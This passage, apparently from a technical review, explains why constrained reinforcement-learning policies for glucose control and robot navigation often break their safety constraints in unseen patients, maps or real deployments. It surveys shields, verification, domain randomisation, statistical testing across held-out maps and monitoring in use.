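Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patients but missed both on the unseen ones. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training. Episode length probably doesn't explain the gap between the results on training and unseen patients. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and test episodes lasted seven, but an appendix indicates that the tests on the training patients also lasted seven days. Training on only one patient probably widened the gap, since the policies couldn't learn how patients differ.

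The shield predicts how glucose would change after each of the policy's most likely actions, and makes an action less likely if the prediction leaves a safe range. The gains in the table are averages over the three forms of diabetes, and are only a rough guide to how much of the loss the shield recovered, because unshielded results differ by up to three points between the two sets of experiments. The largest gain was 14 points, for PPO with a multiplier on type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump. On type 1 diabetes, the shield made CUP very slightly worse.

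New patients also make the shield's predictions less reliable. The shield is designed to keep predicted glucose above 80 mg/dL, a margin of 10 mg/dL over the clinical limit. In a separate test on unseen data, the average prediction error exceeded this margin in five of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age group, and it reached 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes. The paper's safety theorem assumes that errors rarely exceed the margin, and it covers only actions that pass the shield's check. The tested shield sometimes let the policy take an action that had failed this check.

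### What a medical simulator can show about navigation

The diabetes study is good evidence that a policy trained with any of these algorithms can meet a constraint in training but violate it elsewhere. This is relevant to robots because, whatever the application, the algorithms enforce the constraint only in the environments they train on.

The size of the gap in glucose control doesn't predict its size for robots. Time in range is an average, so ten minutes of high glucose hardly affect it, while a single collision makes a whole episode a failure. A policy also can't directly observe a new patient's insulin sensitivity, whereas a robot can often see that the shelves have moved. The shield would be harder to use on a robot because it made the tests take 33 to 41 times as long. That may be acceptable for a glucose controller that makes one decision every five minutes, but not for a robot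 that makes ten a second.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, provide a more direct comparison for navigation. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on five maps and tested it on three new ones. The first new map had more obstacles in familiar rows, the second had narrower passages, and the third had unfamiliar obstacles and even tighter gaps. The table shows how often the robot collided, fell or touched the boundary wall, with each method's safety filter switched on:

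| Method | Training maps | First new map | Second new map | Third new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 0.3% | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
| SEA-Nav | 8.8% | 6.2% | 49.4% | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 9.3% | 25.2% | 36.6% | 53.6% |
| CBF-CF | 8.0% | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |

The last three methods had similar failure rates on the training maps but very different ones on the new maps. SEA-Nav did better on the first new map than in training but failed in every episode on the third. A tester who used only the first new map would have thought it handled new conditions well.

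SAFTER's filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop without hitting anything. The filter helped, but it did not keep the failure rate low on the hardest map. In 30 trials on each of two real layouts, the robot reached its goal 73% and 77% of the time.

Training also rewarded the policy for needing fewer corrections from the filter, similar to the penalty for interventions described earlier. Removing this reward lowered the failure rate from 11.4% to 1.8% on the second map and from 38.6% to 20.6% on the third, although the robot ran out of time more often. Discouraging interventions can therefore make a policy less safe on unfamiliar maps, even when the filter stays on.

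### An earlier warning from small grids

A policy can fail on new maps even if they come from the same distribution as the training maps. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents on random 5 by 5 grids, each with one goal and one lava cell. They tested the agents on new grids from the same generator. Agents trained with a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action still walked into lava on some new grids, even after training on 1,000 different grids.

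Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced these failures, and so did blocking actions that a trained classifier predicted would lead straight into lava. With more than 100 training grids, however, an agent with the classifier reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

Kenton and colleagues then used a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce the number of falls on new levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because a bad jump lands the agent in the lava several steps later, and the agent can't correct its course in the air.

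The newer results on patients and robots show that this problem has persisted in more realistic tasks, including with algorithms designed for safety.

### Checking the actions a sensor error could cause

Sensor errors are another difference between a simulator and a real building. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (May 2026), He, Huang and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to cross an arena with eight obstacles. The training constraint limited the CVaR of the time spent within 0.5 m of an obstacle, which is the average over the worst 10% of episodes. Coming within 0.4 m counted as a collision.

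After training, they examined the states the robot had visited. For each one, a verification tool calculated bounds on every action the policy could choose if each sensor input were wrong by up to 0.01. They then simulated nine actions from within those bounds, including the extremes, for one control interval. A state passed if none of the nine caused a collision. The safety rate is the percentage of visited states that passed:

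| Method | Episodes with a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR constraint (He and colleagues) | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| RCPO, with an expected-cost constraint | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| TD3, with no safety constraint | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| SAC with a multiplier, with an expected-cost constraint | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |

RCPO had a lower average cost than the new method but also a lower safety rate. He et al. take this as evidence that a low average cost can hide risk, and RCPO's higher collision rate is consistent with that. The safety rate can also be misleading, since TD3 had a higher safety rate than RCPO but collided almost four times as often.

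A policy can have both a high safety rate and a high violation probability because the first counts states and the second counts episodes. If every episode has 100 states and one is unsafe, the safety rate is 99%, even though every episode might end in a collision. In the simulated episodes that ended in a collision under the new method, 94.4% of states still counted as safe.

The same difference appeared when He and colleagues put the policy on a real robot in a laboratory with the same layout. Over 500 trials, the collision rate was 8.0%, compared with 1.7% in simulation, while the safety rate was almost unchanged at 99.2%. They attribute the robot's lower success rate to problems of physical deployment, including sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands. The check allows for small sensor errors but not for delays, and it covers only the next control interval. He and colleagues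 say it does not prove that the robot is safe over a whole run.

The simulated collision rate is also uncertain because the tests used ten fixed pairs of starting points and goals. Some of the increase from 1.7% to 8.0% could therefore be due to chance.

### One bad input and a high violation probability

Formal verification can search for dangerous inputs without running episodes. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), an early application to robot navigation, Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained 780 policies for a small robot with seven laser distance sensors and kept only those that had reached their goal in at least 96% of training episodes.

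Amir and colleagues used a verification program to check, for each policy, whether any set of sensor readings would make the robot drive into an obstacle when it could have turned away. The program either finds such an input or proves that none exists within the specified range. It found one for 752 of the 780 policies. When they also searched for endless turning on the spot, only two policies passed every check. They reproduced some of the failures on a real robot.

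A query checks whether a bad input exists, but the violation probability also depends on how often the robot encounters such inputs, so this result does not mean that 96% of the policies were likely to crash. For example, if a policy makes a fatal mistake only for readings that occur in one step out of a million, its violation probability over 150 steps is about 0.015%. That is far below δ = 0.05, but a query would still classify the policy as unsafe.

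A policy that passes the queries can still have a high violation probability. The collision queries covered a single move towards a nearby obstacle, but not people walking into the robot's path or a series of moves that leaves it no way out.

A bad input is still worth investigating because readings that are very rare in the training maps may occur every day in a building with narrower aisles. The designer can recreate the situation in the simulator, estimate how often it would arise in the new building, and add it to the training and test conditions. Formal search is also more thorough than the usual shortcut of following gradients towards a failure. In the collision queries, that shortcut found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations.

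### Varying the training environments

The most direct remedy is to train in many different environments. In domain randomisation, the simulator changes properties such as layout, friction and sensor noise between episodes, so the policy has to work across the whole range. According to Kwon and colleagues, however, researchers studying this method have mainly measured reward and given little attention to how well safety constraints hold up.

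When a simulator randomizes the environment, the chance constraint applies to the average over all the environments. Suppose the simulator chooses equally between 20 types of map, and the policy fails in 60% of episodes on one type and 2% on the others. Its average violation probability is 4.9%, so it meets δ = 0.05, but it would be dangerous in a building where most aisles are of the type it often fails on. A separate constraint for each type would prevent this, provided the designer knows the types in advance.

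Variation can also make the robot more cautious than some buildings require. In the wall example, suppose half of the training floors are good and give a position error of 10 cm, the other half are slippery and give 15 cm, and the robot can't tell which kind it is on. To keep the average collision rate at 5%, it has to pass about 21 cm from the wall. It then collides in about 2% of episodes on the good floors and 8% on the slippery ones. To keep the rate at 5% on the slippery floors, it would have to stay about 25 cm from the wall on every floor.

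A robot that can recognise unfamiliar conditions doesn't have to be equally careful everywhere. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, gave a robot continually updated estimates of the uncertainty in its predictions of pedestrians' movements. The robot reached its goal in 96.93% of episodes under the training conditions, and it was more robust than earlier methods when pedestrians changed speed, behaved differently or walked in groups. These estimates cover only errors in predicting pedestrians, so they would not help with a slippery floor.

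### Holding back environments and counting them

Testing whether a policy works on new maps requires maps that were not used to train or choose it. Fresh episodes on the training maps can't reveal that the policy has memorised those maps. If the designer uses results from the held-out maps to improve the policy, the final test needs another set of new maps.

The number of maps matters as well as the number of episodes. Suppose that the rare type from the first example makes up 20% of maps, so the true violation probability is 6.8%. A tester draws ten maps at random and runs 300 episodes on each. The exact binomial test treats the results as 3,000 independent episodes and accepts the policy for δ = 0.05 if there are no more than about 130 failures:

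| Rare maps among the ten | Chance of drawing this many | Expected failures | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 30 | Accepted |
| One | 27% | 117 | Accepted |
| Two or more | 62% | 204 or more | Not accepted |

The unsafe policy has about a 35% chance of passing, although the test is supposed to limit this chance to 5%. Episodes on the same map have the same risk, so these 3,000 episodes estimate the average risk about as precisely as 47 episodes on 47 different maps. If every episode used a new random map, the binomial test would be valid and the policy would almost never pass.

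If new maps are hard to obtain, the tester can run several episodes on each map and use each map's failure rate as one data point. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid upper bound on the average risk, but with ten maps the bound is 39 percentage points above the observed average. It takes about 1,000 maps to reduce this gap to 4 points.

The tester can also calculate an upper bound on the share of maps or patients for which the policy is unsafe. Even if all nine unseen patients in one of the diabetes groups had been safe, up to 28% of similar patients could still have been unsafe, at 95% confidence. For three new maps, as in the tests by Cinun and Hu, the bound would be 63% if the policy were safe on all three. That calculation assumes random maps, but Cinun and Hu chose theirs to be increasingly difficult. Their 500 episodes per map measure the risk on those three maps well but give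 little information about others.

Held-out maps drawn at random from a simulator represent only what that simulator can generate. If it never generates glass doors, testing on more maps or requiring a higher confidence level will not show how the robot behaves near one.

### Monitoring the robot in use

Some differences will become apparent only after the robot starts work. The operator can keep testing the constraint by recording every episode and running the betting test from the section on validation in reverse, betting against the claim that the violation probability is at most δ. The stake grows after a failure and shrinks a little after a safe episode, and the operator stops the robot when the stake reaches twenty times its starting value.

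If the violation probability rises to 30%, a well-chosen bet typically detects the change after about ten episodes. If it rises to 6.8%, detection takes about 1,000 episodes, including more than 60 failures. Monitoring failures therefore works well for detecting large changes, but people may get hurt before it detects a small one.

The operator can monitor the conditions instead of waiting for failures. In the example with two types of map, the policy exceeds δ = 0.05 once the rare type makes up more than 13.8% of episodes, and the operator can track that share without observing any collisions. This works only for map types whose risk the tester has already measured.

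A third option is to have the robot ask for help when it is unsure. Kenton and colleagues found that disagreement between their five CoinRun agents helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels. It was less useful for predicting falls ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels. A robot that relies on such warnings must get them early enough to stop, because a warning one step before the lava is too late if the agent is already in the air.
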